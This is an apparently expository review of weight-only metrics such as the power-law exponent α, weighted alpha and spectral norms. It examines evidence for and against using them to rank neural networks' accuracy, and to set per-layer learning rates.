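Wilson and colleagues compared the score with top-5 accuracy on ImageNet (how often the right class is among a model's five best guesses). They used pretrained image models from torchvision, a public collection, and chose the best r for each model from its weights alone. They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is −1 when the order by score is exactly the reverse of the order by accuracy. A useful free energy should have a strongly negative correlation. They used the WeightWatcher program for the comparison with older metrics.

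| Models | Free energy | Squared Frobenius norm | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older ResNet, VGG and DenseNet weights | 0.48 | −0.88 | 0.54 |
| Current torchvision weights, without dropout models or vision transformers | −0.71 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Models with dropout before the last layer | 0.00 | −0.42 | −0.08 |
| Vision transformers | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.77 |

The free energy does well only in the second row. Dropout is a training technique that randomly switches off features so that a network does not rely on particular combinations of them. Wilson and colleagues suggest that dropout prevents complex correlations from forming in the last layer, or breaks the division into features and weights. They also suspect that this division is too crude for vision transformers. Both explanations are plausible, but they proposed them after the failures, and the correlation of −0.71 covers only the models left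 after the failing groups were excluded.

The exponent α is a poor predictor of accuracy throughout. The theory predicts a negative correlation between the two, but on current weights the correlation is 0.58. Wilson and colleagues report this correlation separately for seven model families, and it is positive in five. The correlations between the norms and accuracy also change sign between the older and the current weights. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the current weights, which developers have tuned heavily for accuracy, may be over-regularised.

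The language model tests covered six sizes of Pythia on LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, and six sizes of Qwen3.5 on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. The correlations were −0.66 for Pythia and −0.77 for Qwen3.5. With only six models in each series, chance would produce a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, about 18% of the time for Pythia and 10% for Qwen3.5. Model size is also an obvious alternative predictor, because larger models in a series usually score higher and an examiner can read the size directly from the weights.

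Wilson and colleagues also followed single networks during training. For ResNet50 on two small image datasets, the score's correlation with test error was above 0.9, and the lowest error occurred when the heaviness ratio reached its theoretical optimum. But they set r from the epoch (one pass through the training data) with the lowest test error, which requires test data. When they set r from the current weights at each epoch, the correlation was very poor.

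Much of the result follows from how Wilson and colleagues chose r. The ratio is optimal when the mean eigenvalue equals 1/r, and they set 1/r to the mean eigenvalue at the best epoch, so the ratio had to reach its optimum at about that epoch. If test error falls and then rises while the weights steadily change in size, a strong correlation is almost unavoidable. They list tuning r after the fact as a limitation. Until someone can derive r in advance, an outsider cannot use the score to tell whether an image model has overfitted.

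Both ways of choosing r worked for Pythia, with correlations above 0.96 within a run. This is better evidence, but test error and κ both changed steadily during training, and any two steadily changing quantities correlate. Results for earlier layers were mixed. In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, the score of the query and key matrices correlated strongly in the wrong direction in most layers.

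The rescaling symmetry affects this score too. If the 3 by 2 matrix from the start is the last layer of a ReLU network, dividing its first row by 10 and compensating in the previous layer lowers the excess from 0.255 to less than 0.001. A developer could therefore get a nearly perfect score without improving the model.

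## Ranking models from their weights alone

The free energy is one of several scores that reduce each layer's spectrum to a single number and average it over the layers. The others are older and simpler. According to the theory, a lower average on any of these scores should go with a more accurate model. Researchers have tested this on hundreds of models with known accuracy.

### Five scores

In the table, λ stands for the eigenvalues of WᵀW without the division by N, and logarithms are base 10. Each formula gives the value for one layer.

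| Score | Value for one layer | Depends on the scale of the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Log Frobenius norm | log Σ λᵢ | Yes |
| Log spectral norm | log λmax | Yes |
| Mean α | α | No |
| Weighted alpha | α · log λmax | Yes |
| Log α-norm | log Σ λᵢ^α | Yes |

A layer with α = 3 and a largest eigenvalue of 100 has a weighted alpha of 3 × log₁₀ 100 = 6. If its only other sizeable eigenvalue is 50, the log α-norm is 6.05. The two scores are usually close because raising eigenvalues to the power α makes the largest one dominate the sum in the log α-norm.

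Martin and Mahoney (2019), in *Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies*, introduced weighted alpha to reconcile their theory, in which a small α is good, with learning theory, in which a small norm is good. The two conflict because layers with a small α often have a large norm. The paper proposes that α · log λmax is roughly equal to the log of the sum of the eigenvalues (the squared Frobenius norm). It derives this for square random matrices with α close to 1, where the largest eigenvalue makes up nearly the whole sum. For larger α it relies on simulations and on the observation that the two quantities rise together in real layers. The quantities cannot be equal in typical layers. With α = 3 and λmax = 100, the eigenvalues would have to add up to a million, which takes at least 10,000 of them. Weighted alpha therefore has to be judged by how well it predicts accuracy.

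The ranking by weighted alpha also depends on whether WᵀW is divided by N. Suppose two layers both have a λmax of 100, one with α = 3 and the other with α = 4. Their weighted alphas are 6 and 8, so the first looks better. Dividing WᵀW by N = 1,000, as in the definition of X, changes log λmax to −1 and the scores to −3 and −4, so the second looks better.

### Changing the scores without changing the network

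The rescaling symmetry multiplies one layer of a ReLU network by b and divides the next by b. The first layer's log norms rise by 2 log b and the second's fall by the same amount, so the averages stay as they were. Mean α does not change either. But weighted alpha multiplies each shift by that layer's own α, so its average over L layers changes by

2(α₁ − α₂) · log b / L

and the log α-norm changes by exactly the same amount. In a ten-layer network whose first two layers have exponents of 2 and 4, a b of 1,000 lowers both scores by 1.2. A larger b lowers them further and a b below 1 raises them, so whenever two neighbouring layers have different exponents, their owner can set weighted alpha and the log α-norm to any value.

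The log norms are harder to manipulate. Rescaling single neurons can raise them without limit but cannot lower them below a fixed bound, because the product of the layers' norms is never smaller than the norm of the layers' matrix product, which rescaling doesn't change. Batch normalisation removes this lower bound. It standardises each neuron's output, so one can scale the preceding weights to any positive norm and adjust the stored averages to match without changing the network's output.

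Rescaling individual neurons can also change mean α. If the neurons' scales follow a power law, even a random layer gets a power-law tail.

### The survey of published models

These manipulations matter only if someone attempts them. *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks* (Martin, Peng and Mahoney, 2020; published in *Nature Communications* in 2021) is the main evidence for ranking models by their weights, and it covers models that nobody had altered. Martin, Peng and Mahoney downloaded pretrained models, ran WeightWatcher on them and compared the scores with the accuracies that the models' publishers had reported.

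Their most detailed analysis covers four series of ImageNet classifiers, each a set of models that share a basic design. ResNet-1K is a second, larger collection of ResNets from another source. Each cell gives R², the share of the variation in accuracy that a straight line accounts for, with Kendall's τ in brackets. Kendall's τ is the share of model pairs that score and accuracy rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A τ of −1 means that a lower score always went with higher accuracy.

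| Series | Models | Log Frobenius norm | Log spectral norm | Weighted alpha | Log α-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 6 | 0.88 (−0.79) | 0.98 (−0.93) | 0.92 (−0.93) | 0.96 (−0.93) |
| ResNet | 5 | 0.92 (−1.0) | 0.90 (−1.0) | 0.96 (−1.0) | 0.90 (−1.0) |
| ResNet-1K | 19 | 0.81 (−0.79) | 0.74 (−0.79) | 0.89 (−0.89) | 0.88 (−0.88) |
| DenseNet | 4 | 0.93 (−1.0) | 0.99 (−1.0) | 0.98 (−1.0) | 0.97 (−1.0) |

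(The VGG count is probably a slip. The survey elsewhere lists eight VGG models, and a τ of −0.93 fits eight models with one pair in the wrong order.)

These correlations are strong, but the series are short. Four models would fall in the predicted order by chance one time in 24. Only the ResNet-1K series is long enough to distinguish between the scores. In that series, weighted alpha misorders about 9 of the 171 pairs, compared with about 18 for either norm.

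Depth could also explain these rankings. The five ResNets have between 18 and 152 layers, and accuracy rises with each increase in depth, so counting layers also ranks them perfectly. In all three main series, the shallowest model is the least accurate and the deepest or largest is the most accurate. A high correlation within such a series shows that the score changes steadily with size, but not that it would detect a badly trained model of a given size.

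Martin and colleagues also analysed a much wider collection of image models, with detailed results for 27 combinations of architecture and dataset. The average τ, signed so that positive values agree with the theory, is 0.65 for the log Frobenius norm, 0.64 for weighted alpha and 0.52 for the log spectral norm. Weighted alpha did better than the Frobenius norm on the 13 ImageNet series (0.75 against 0.56) and worse on the 14 series trained on smaller datasets (0.54 against 0.74). They conclude that the power-law scores are better overall, but their summary table cannot support this because it lists mean R² values of about 3.9, and R² cannot exceed 1.

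The selection of models also makes the scores look better. Martin and colleagues removed two EfficientNet models as outliers after inspecting the plots. They also removed a series of ResNeXt models because it was the only one with no trend in the norms. According to its caption, their summary table includes only architectures whose scores correlate positively with test error. These exclusions leave out the cases needed to estimate how often the method fails.

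### Scale collapse

The survey's most useful comparison is between two OpenAI language models, GPT and GPT2-small. They have the same architecture and number of layers, but OpenAI trained GPT2-small on more and better text, and it is clearly the better model.

| Model | Log Frobenius norm | Log spectral norm | Weighted alpha | Log α-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 1.64 | 1.72 | 7.01 | 7.28 |
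| GPT2-small | 2.04 | 2.54 | 9.62 | 9.87 |
| GPT2-medium | 2.08 | 2.58 | 9.74 | 10.01 |
| GPT2-large | 1.85 | 1.99 | 7.67 | 7.94 |
| GPT2-xl | 1.86 | 1.92 | 7.17 | 7.51 |

All four scores rank GPT above GPT2-small, although GPT2-small is the better model. Weighted alpha also ranks GPT above GPT2-xl, the largest and most capable model in the table. GPT scores well because many of its layers have unusually small spectral norms. Its typical λmax is about 50, compared with about 350 in GPT2-small. Martin and colleagues call this scale collapse, a state in which some layers have shrunk far more than others. A small norm is normally a good sign, so scores that include the norm rate GPT too highly.

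Mean α ranks this pair correctly. GPT has many layers with a large α, some as high as 12, while GPT2-small has none above 6 and a lower average. But mean α hardly separates the other models. GPT2-medium scores 3.82 and the much larger GPT2-xl 3.81, while GPT2-large, which is between them in size, scores 3.97.

Martin and colleagues report a second case of scale collapse in ResNet20, a small CIFAR-10 classifier compressed with the Distiller software package. Compression lowered accuracy from 91.45% to 91.02%, so the original model should have had smaller spectral norms than the compressed one, but its norms were larger. The example is weak evidence because the accuracy gap amounts to 43 of 10,000 test images. The explanation is also inconsistent, since the survey first defines the problem as compressed layers with unexpectedly small norms and then attributes it to compression increasing the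 norms of two layers. The exponents are ambiguous too, because the original model has the lower mean α, as the theory predicts, but also has two layers with an α above 6, which Martin and colleagues take as a sign of poor training that compression repaired.

One recommendation is to rank good models by weighted α and to use mean α to tell good models from bad ones. Someone examining an unfamiliar model does not know which case applies. If weighted α and mean α rank two models differently, it is sensible to check the spectral norms layer by layer before trusting either ranking.

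### A contest and a Simpson's paradox

Entrants in a 2020 contest at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, had to predict how well networks generalise. The organisers released about 150 small image classifiers in groups. Networks in the same group had the same depth and differed only in the width of some layers and in training settings such as batch size, dropout and weight decay. Depth therefore can't confound comparisons within a group, which makes these data a better test than the published series.

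Martin and Mahoney (2021) computed the scores for these networks in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*. The table shows the average τ within groups. The theories behind all four scores predict a negative τ.

| Score | VGG-like networks on CIFAR-10 (6 groups) | Network-in-Network models on house numbers (4 groups) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean α | −0.41 | −0.63 |
| Log spectral norm | 0.61 | 0.36 |
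| Log Frobenius norm | 0.07 | −0.57 |
| Weighted alpha | 0.11 | −0.53 |

In all ten groups, mean α correlated with accuracy in the predicted direction, and the log spectral norm correlated with it in the wrong direction. In the second set of networks, however, both trends reversed when Martin and Mahoney pooled the groups across all depths, so that higher accuracy went with a higher α and a lower spectral norm.

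A reversal of this kind is called Simpson's paradox. Suppose two shallow networks have α = 3.0 and 2.5 and accuracies of 80% and 82%, while two deep ones have α = 4.0 and 3.5 and accuracies of 90% and 92%. Within each pair, the network with the lower α is more accurate, but across all four, accuracy tends to increase with α because depth raises both.

Martin and Mahoney conclude that scale metrics follow large changes in architecture, such as depth, and shape metrics follow changes in training settings. They present weighted alpha as a combination of the two that corrects for both paradoxes, and suggest that this explains its success on published models. The CIFAR-10 results do not support that explanation. Weighted alpha's τ was near zero in five of the six groups, between −0.06 and 0.10, and in the sixth it was 0.70 in the wrong direction. Martin and Mahoney describe many of these networks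 as overtrained, since test accuracy fell as training accuracy approached 100%. Overtraining may well explain the failure, but it is one of the problems an examiner would want the score to detect.

Someone comparing two downloaded models usually faces differences in architecture and in training at once. The contest results give no rule for that situation.

### Translation models trained for the purpose

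In *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics*, Yang, Theisen and colleagues (2022) trained 360 transformers to translate German into English. They varied the learning rate, the width, the depth and the number of training sentences, which ranged from 160,000 to 2.56 million. They compared 28 metrics with the BLEU score, which measures how closely a translation matches a human reference.

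Earlier work mostly tried to predict the generalisation gap, but language models rarely fit their training text perfectly, so a bad model can have a small gap. A model with 20% training error and 21% test error has a gap of 1 point, but it is worse than a model with 10% and 15%, which has a gap of 5 points. Yang and colleagues therefore looked at test performance directly. In their translation experiments, norm-based metrics followed the gap well but often ranked the models in the opposite order of their quality. The metrics they class as shape metrics mostly ranked the models correctly, both during training and when only the learning rate or the amount of data varied.

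The two that followed BLEU best during training were not α. Yang and colleagues found that a power law fits poorly when α exceeds about 4, which is common in weaker models, so they also fitted the truncated power law,

p(x) ∝ x^(−β) · exp(−cx)

and a plain exponential, exp(−cx). (They write c as λ.) The cut-off rate c from the plain exponential had the highest median correlation and c from the truncated power law the second highest, with a lower c going with a better model. But c is not a shape metric in the sense used here, because it falls to a hundredth of its value if all weights grow tenfold. Part of its success may simply reflect weights growing as training goes on. The exponent β and the quality of the truncated fit, which do not depend on scale, were also among the best metrics, so scale is probably not the whole explanation.

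Simpson's paradox appeared here too. When Yang and colleagues added networks trained with very large learning rates, the overall trend ran opposite to the trend within each group. They note that analysts often have to keep such poorly trained models from biasing the results. Doing so is reasonable when testing a theory of well-trained networks, but circular when the purpose is to find out whether a model is well trained. Among the shape metrics, stable rank also did poorly when width varied, because wider matrices have a larger stable rank whatever their quality.

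### Training a predictor instead

Without any theory, a learning algorithm can find which features of the weights go with accuracy. In *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020) trained about 120,000 very small convolutional networks, each with 4,970 weights, on four image datasets. They varied the training settings at random and never stopped a bad run early. They used half the networks to train accuracy predictors and the rest to test them.

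Predictions were most accurate when the input was 56 simple statistics: the mean, variance and five percentiles of the weights and of the biases (constants that a layer adds to its outputs) in each of four layers. A model built from decision trees used these to predict test accuracy with an R² of 0.984 on a greyscale version of CIFAR-10 and between 0.986 and 0.993 on the other three datasets. Eight norms, one for the weights and one for the biases of each layer, gave an R² of 0.96 on CIFAR-10. The training settings alone gave 0.93.

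These numbers are far better than the results from the spectral scores, but the task was easier. Many of the networks had failed to train and performed at chance, so much of the task was separating failures from successes. For the CIFAR-10 networks trained with Adam or the similar optimiser RMSProp, the largest bias in the final layer alone separated the two perfectly. None of the networks overfitted, so training accuracy and test accuracy were practically the same.

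The predictor also ranked unfamiliar networks less accurately. When Unterthiner and colleagues trained it on one dataset and tested it on another, τ was between 0.60 and 0.80, compared with 0.85 to 0.93 on the same dataset. On 216 larger ResNets that could overfit, the τ between test accuracy and the predictions of a version that used only the final layer's statistics was 0.28, 0.59 and 0.32 for the three widths. Its predictions correlated slightly better with training accuracy, which suggests that they reflect successful training more than generalisation.

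Shuffling the weights within each layer destroys what the network learned but leaves every mean, variance and percentile among the 56 statistics unchanged, so the predictor would give the shuffled network the same accuracy as the original. The predictor works because, among networks trained in the ordinary way, the distribution of the weights is related to how the training went. It does not measure the function that the network computes. The spectral scores use largely different information, because α depends mostly on how the weights are arranged.

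A learned predictor also needs a training set of models. Nobody can train 30,000 large language models to build that set, and there is no reason to assume that a predictor calibrated on small image networks would work on them.

### What a ranking within a series supports

Suppose a developer publishes five sizes of a model but reports accuracies for only four. If weighted alpha ranks those four correctly, it can also give a fair guess at the fifth model's rank, provided the developer trained it the same way. The same reasoning applies to successive checkpoints of one training run. Weighted alpha does not give a model's absolute accuracy or show how it compares with another developer's model. Martin and colleagues advise caution when comparing very different architectures because typical values of α differ between them; in some DenseNet layers, for example, α reaches 8.

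Even within a series, larger models are usually deeper, train on more data and score higher, so any quantity that changes with size will appear to predict accuracy. Publication date also matters because training recipes change. In the comparison by Wilson and colleagues, the norms that correlated with accuracy on older torchvision weights had the opposite correlation on newer ones. A useful check is therefore whether the score still ranks models of the same size and date, and the contest groups come closest to providing it. Altering a layer in a single model and measuring the effect is a stronger test than any correlation between finished models.

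Most of this evidence comes from Martin and Mahoney, who have a stake in the method. They co-wrote the survey, the contest analysis and the study of translation models, and WeightWatcher is their own program. Unterthiner and colleagues at Google independently confirmed that weights alone carry information about accuracy, but they did not test α. The survey's notebooks and data are public, so others can rerun it. The most informative addition would be to show how well the number of layers or weights ranks the same models, which neither the survey nor the contest analysis does.

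## What happens when layers or their exponents are changed

Researchers have tested whether accuracy depends on α by replacing individual layers with random ones, training networks whose exponents were held fixed, and setting each layer's learning rate based on its α.

### Robust and critical layers

Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, tested how much a trained network depends on each of its layers. They reset one layer to random values, left the others as trained, and measured test accuracy without further training. They reset layers in two ways. Re-initialisation restores the values the layer had before training, which requires a checkpoint from the start, and re-randomisation draws new values from the same distribution. A layer is robust ("ambient" in the 2019 text) if the network loses little accuracy and critical if it loses a lot. They set no numerical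 threshold because the contrast between the two kinds was sharp in their networks.

One of these networks had three hidden layers of 256 neurons and classified handwritten digits from MNIST. Re-randomising any of its layers reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. Restoring the first layer's initial weights also reduced accuracy severely, but the other layers worked almost as well with their initial weights as with their trained ones. How far a layer's weights moved during training did not obviously predict its robustness. The upper layers were more robust in wider networks, though this trend was weaker on the harder images of CIFAR-10.

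ResNets add each block's input to its output through a "skip connection". Many of their blocks were robust to re-randomisation as well as re-initialisation. In a 152-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, re-initialising one block raised the error rate from 8.54% to 8.74% on average. In a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet, the rise was from 34.74% to 38.54%, with large differences between blocks. When Zhang and colleagues reset all the individually robust layers of the 152-layer network together, it performed poorly. It performed much better after a carefully chosen reset of about half its layers.

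### One hundred small networks

In *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026) tested α using robust layers, which can be replaced with little effect on what a network does. They argue that replacing such a layer should also have little effect on a metric of the network's quality. Their strategy comes from Dinh and colleagues, who showed that sharpness can change while a network's function stays the same.

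Mason-Williams and colleagues trained 100 networks on MNIST, each with five hidden layers of 512 neurons and therefore six weight matrices. The networks classified 96.8% of the test digits correctly on average. Each layer's average α, measured with WeightWatcher, was between 3.8 and 4.8, well inside the range of 2 to 6 that they take from the theory as healthy. They then replaced one layer at a time. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

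| Layer | α after training | Re-initialised | Re-randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.82 | −39.9 | −86.9 |
| 2 | 4.21 | −6.3 | −86.7 |
| 3 | 4.13 | −1.9 | −86.6 |
| 4 | 4.14 | −1.4 | −87.4 |
| 5 | 4.19 | −1.7 | −87.0 |
| 6 | 3.79 | −7.0 | −86.8 |

Re-initialising layer 3, 4 or 5 lowered accuracy by 1 to 2 points, but the α of the replaced layer often rose far above 6. Re-randomising any layer cut accuracy to about 10%, which is chance for ten digits, but in some of these networks the α of the replaced layer stayed near 5. Averaged over the layers, the Spearman correlation between α and accuracy was −0.05.

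The healthy α values in the ruined networks arise by chance. Mason-Williams and colleagues generated 10,000 random 512 by 512 matrices with the same initialisation. Their median α was 9.0, but individual values ran from 3.5 to 56.6, and 17% fell between 2 and 6, which would make an untrained layer look healthy. For the 768 by 768 layers of an image transformer, the share was about 8%. A random matrix has no power-law tail, so small random variations in its spectrum determine which threshold WeightWatcher selects.

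Both kinds of replacement insert a random matrix from the same distribution, yet one barely affects accuracy and the other destroys it. Mason-Williams and colleagues trace much of the difference to the signs of the weights. When they gave a re-randomised layer the signs of the original starting weights, the network recovered part of its lost accuracy. The other layers had presumably learned to work with the pattern those signs produce, much as the later layers did in the image network that Staats and colleagues trained with its first two layers frozen.

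A measure that uses data tracked the damage better. Mason-Williams and colleagues counted how often corresponding neurons in the original and replacement layers differed in whether they activated on the test images, and this count had a correlation of −0.78 with accuracy. Computing it requires the original layer as well as the images, so it can measure how much a replacement changed the layer but not the quality of an unfamiliar layer.

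### Larger models

The same paper extends the test to pretrained models. The starting weights of ResNet34, the image transformer ViT and the two GPT-2 models are not public, so Mason-Williams and colleagues could only re-randomise each layer, which they did ten times. For the language models, accuracy is the share of next tokens in Wikipedia text that the model predicts correctly.

| Model | Original accuracy | Mean α as trained | Replacements that kept accuracy within 10% of the original | Correlation between α and accuracy |
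|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 73.3% | 3.38 | 2% | 0.01 |
| ViT | 79.1% | 4.29 | 84% | −0.04 |
| GPT-2 | 39.1% | 3.87 | 90% | −0.04 |
| GPT-2 Large | 43.9% | 4.01 | 97% | −0.13 |

(The paper's own table of these results appears to have swapped predictions and outcomes. The shares in the fourth column follow the reading that agrees with its counts for each type of layer.)

Many transformer layers were robust to re-randomisation. Re-randomising the query, key and value weights in one block of ViT lowered accuracy from 79.1% to 77.8% on average, while the α of the replaced layer averaged 18. In GPT-2 Large, the same replacement lowered accuracy from 43.9% to 43.6%, with an average α of 23. Most cases of good α and bad performance came from ResNet34. In 25 of its 370 replacements, the new layer had an α between 2 and 6, and none of those networks kept its accuracy.

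Pythia-1B's starting weights are public, so its layers could be both re-initialised and re-randomised. Re-initialising an attention matrix reduced accuracy from 47.7% to between 42% and 43% on average, and re-initialising the first feedforward matrix reduced it to 33%. Mason-Williams and colleagues describe accuracy as "typically preserved" in this experiment, which is generous for a 14-point loss. Re-initialisation preserved hardly more accuracy than re-randomisation, unlike in the MNIST networks.

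### What a replaced layer can prove

Replacing a robust layer changes a network's output, whereas the rescaling symmetry does not. Re-initialising layer 4 of the MNIST networks changed about 3% of their predictions and raised the error rate by almost half, from 3.2% to 4.6%. Mason-Williams and colleagues call the replacement a "functionally preserving" reparametrisation, though they acknowledge that it preserves the network's predictions only approximately. Their result is therefore weaker than Dinh and colleagues' proof for sharpness.

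The high α in a robust layer may also be a correct sign that the layer is poorly trained, as Martin and Mahoney's theory implies. A re-initialised layer is not trained at all, and the network copes because it has redundancy. Zhou et al., in *Are All Layers Created Equal*, a later paper with almost the same title as Zhang and colleagues', likewise report that the middle layers of deeper models contribute little. A redundant layer with a large α is a counterexample to the claim that every layer of a good model has a healthy exponent, but it is consistent with the claim that a large α marks an undertrained layer.

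The near-zero correlations follow almost entirely from the design of the experiment. A re-randomised layer is a new random matrix, so its α depends on its shape and on chance, while the network's accuracy depends mostly on which layer was replaced. Among layers of the same shape, α and accuracy therefore have no connection. The MNIST results fit this explanation. Among the replacements that kept accuracy within 10% of the original, 17% had an α between 2 and 6, the same share as among random 512 by 512 matrices in general. For the same reason, neither α nor any other number computed from the replaced layer alone could have distinguished re-initialised layers from re-randomised ones.

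Healthy spectra in every layer cannot prove that a model works, because a layer's usefulness depends on how it fits the layers around it, and its spectrum contains no information about that fit. For example, shuffling the order of the neurons in one trained layer without reordering the next layer to match would leave every singular value, and therefore α, unchanged, but it would normally ruin the network.

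A more relevant test of the theory is whether the α of a trained layer predicts how much the network depends on that layer. Of the six layers in the MNIST networks, layer 1 was by far the most critical and had the highest α, which under the theory would make it the least well trained. Layer 6 had the lowest α and was the second most critical. Six layers of three different shapes cannot establish a trend, but these results do not suggest that a low α identifies the important layers.

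The same three researchers had made a shorter version of their argument in a 2025 workshop paper, *Data Free Metrics Are Not Reparameterisation Invariant*. As of early October 2026, Martin and Mahoney do not appear to have published a reply to either paper.

### Training with the singular values held fixed

Mason-Williams and colleagues also changed the exponent directly. They gave every layer of the MNIST network a set of singular values with a chosen α, froze those values and trained only the singular vectors, which set the layer's input and output directions. They trained ten networks with α between 2 and 6, ten with α between 10 and 12, and ten with α between 18 and 20.

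Mason-Williams and colleagues report no statistically meaningful difference in accuracy between the three groups. The networks with α between 18 and 20 reached 90.2%, so a network can learn this task with an exponent far outside the healthy range. However, normally trained networks reached 96.8%, and a simple linear classifier gets about 92% on MNIST, so the experiment compares three groups that all learned rather poorly. They attribute the shortfall to the strong regularising effect of fixed singular values.

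A companion experiment freed different parts of the matrices. All singular values started at 1, and the networks had no biases.

| What training could change | Test accuracy | Mean α at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Singular values and both sets of directions | 97.5% | 34.5 |
| Singular values and input directions | 97.4% | 33.3 |
| Singular values and output directions | 96.5% | 26.2 |
| Both sets of directions | 95.5% | About 100,000 |
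| Input directions only | 94.9% | About 100,000 |
| Output directions only | 93.2% | About 100,000 |
| Singular values only | 37.2% | 10.2 |

The most accurate networks had an average α of 34.5, far above the healthy range of 2 to 6, and the least accurate had the α closest to that range. The values near 100,000 have no meaning as exponents, since a spectrum of equal singular values has no tail. These accuracy results are good evidence that the healthy range does not apply to networks with an unusual initialisation.

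The table also suggests that most of the learning happens in the directions, although the comparison is uneven because a network that can change only its singular values has 2,570 adjustable numbers, while the full network has about 1.5 million weights. The singular values still matter, since training them along with both sets of directions cut the error rate from 4.5% to 2.5%.

### The influence of initialisation

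Mason-Williams and colleagues suggest that initialisation partly explains why so many good models have layers with an α between 2 and 6, even if α has little to do with performance. They trained 410 MNIST networks from initial spectra that ranged from all singular values being equal to only one being non-zero.

The final α rose with the initial α. Networks with a standard initialisation ended in the healthy range. Networks that started with more even spectra also learned the task, and their α fell during training but often stayed above 6. Networks that started with an α between about 1 and 3 failed to learn, and their α barely changed. A plausible reason for the failure is that a matrix dominated by a few directions discards most of its input.

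These runs also give the theory some support, because training pushed high exponents down towards the healthy range, as Martin and Mahoney's self-regularisation predicts. The final α seems to depend on both the layer's starting point and how far training has moved it from there, so the same value can mean different things in models with different initialisations, and the final weights alone don't show how much each effect contributed.

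### Which claims survive

Mason-Williams and colleagues conclude that metrics from random matrix theory are unrelated to performance or training, but their evidence supports a narrower conclusion. An α between 2 and 6 does not show that a layer is well trained, because a sizeable minority of random layers also have one. It does not show that the network needs the layer either. A model can also perform well with α outside this range. The best network in the table above had an average α of 34.5, and transformers keep working when a layer's α rises to 20.

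α is related to training. In Pythia-1B, the trained layers had a mean α of 4.8, while the random replacements averaged between 22 and 34, and none fell in the healthy range. In GPT-2 Large, 8 of the 1,450 replacements fell in that range. In a transformer of this size with a standard initialisation, α therefore detects untrained layers fairly well, though it cannot show whether the missing training matters.

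The experiments replace one layer at a time, so they also do not test whether the more accurate of two published, conventionally trained ResNets tends to have a lower weighted alpha.

Mason-Williams and colleagues also found little statistical support for the exponent. They compared power-law and log-normal fits in 345 layers of the five large models. The log-normal fitted significantly better in 20 layers and the power law in none, with no significant difference in the other 325. This agrees with the doubts that Thamm and colleagues raised about the tails.

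Anyone with an open-weight model and some text can run the replacement test. Mason-Williams and colleagues report that each replacement in GPT-2 Large takes about one minute on a GPU. Unlike α, the test shows which layers a model depends on.

### Using α to set learning rates

Several groups have used α during training or compression. Their methods depend on the claim that, within one network, the layers with the largest α have the most left to learn. This is weaker than the claim that α can rank different models.

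*Temperature Balancing, Layer-wise Weight Analysis, and Neural Network Training* (2023) introduced TempBalance, which sets each layer's learning rate based on its spectrum. The paper reports that TempBalance clearly outperforms ordinary SGD and a carefully tuned penalty on the spectral norm. *AlphaDecay* (He, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2025) uses layer spectra to set weight decay in language models. Layers with heavier tails get a weaker penalty because they are thought to have learned more.

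He, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *One LR Doesn't Fit All*, set learning rates for language models of 60 million to 3 billion parameters. Every 100 updates during the first fifth of training, their method estimates α for each layer from the top half of its eigenvalues. The layer's learning rate is then

rate = η · (1 + (s − 1) · (α − α_min) / (α_max − α_min))

where η is the ordinary rate, α_min and α_max are the lowest and highest exponents in the network, and s is 5. If the exponents run from 2 to 4, a layer at 2 trains at the ordinary rate, a layer at 3 trains three times as fast and a layer at 4 five times as fast. The rates change gradually, since sudden jumps disturbed training.

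The table compares the perplexity that this method reached with the perplexity under a uniform learning rate.

| Model | Training tokens | Uniform rate | Rates set by α | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 1.5 billion | 21.94 | 20.30 | 7.5% |
| 135 million | 3 billion | 17.86 | 17.03 | 4.6% |
| 350 million | 7 billion | 12.96 | 12.71 | 1.9% |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 9.77 | 9.59 | 1.8% |
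| 3 billion | 30 billion | 9.02 | 8.86 | 1.8% |
| 1 billion | 100 billion | 8.70 | 8.67 | 0.3% |

The improvement for the 135-million-parameter model is much larger than the variation between runs. In six repeated runs, the gap was about 0.7 and the standard deviation about 0.05. These figures assume that the columns of the published table are out of order, as they seem to be, because its values match the other results only on that reading. The gain shrinks as models grow, and the gain in perplexity nearly disappears when the 1-billion-parameter model trains on five times as much text. In that longer run, average accuracy on seven sets of common-sense questions still rose from 51.16% to 51.86%, compared with a rise from 47.09% to 49.02% in the shorter run.

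### Would any variation between layers do?

A gain over a uniform learning rate might come simply from giving layers different rates. He and colleagues tested this by assigning the rates at random and by inverting the rule, so that layers with a small α got the highest rates.

| Model | Uniform | Random | Inverted | Rates set by α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 17.86 | 17.97 | 27.18 | 17.03 |
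| 350 million | 12.96 | 13.12 | 20.98 | 12.71 |

Random learning rates were slightly worse than a uniform rate, and inverted rates were far worse. The gain therefore depends on which layers get the higher rates, and α is at least a roughly correct guide to choosing them. Training every layer faster also failed. When He and colleagues gave all layers of the 135-million-parameter model five times the ordinary rate, its perplexity rose to 70.81.

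This still doesn't prove that the method needs α. In these models, the attention matrices have low exponents throughout training and the feedforward matrices have higher ones, so a rule based on α is close to one based on layer type. The difference comes partly from the matrices' shapes. In the 135-million-parameter model, the attention matrices are 768 by 768 and the feedforward matrices are 768 by 2,048. With the threshold at the median, pure noise gives an exponent of about 2.1 for the first shape and about 3 for the second, so the rule would assign higher rates to the feedforward matrices even before training.

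The embedding matrix, which turns each token into a list of numbers, is much more elongated and has a persistently high α. Following an earlier study of sharpness, He and colleagues fix its learning rate at five times the ordinary rate instead of setting it from α, and they report that this adjustment matters for the result. Their comparison with TempBalance, which follows the same theory without such adjustments, gives an estimate of how much of the gain comes from them. TempBalance achieved about a quarter of the full improvement over a uniform rate in the 60-million-parameter model and about four fifths in the 135-million-parameter model.

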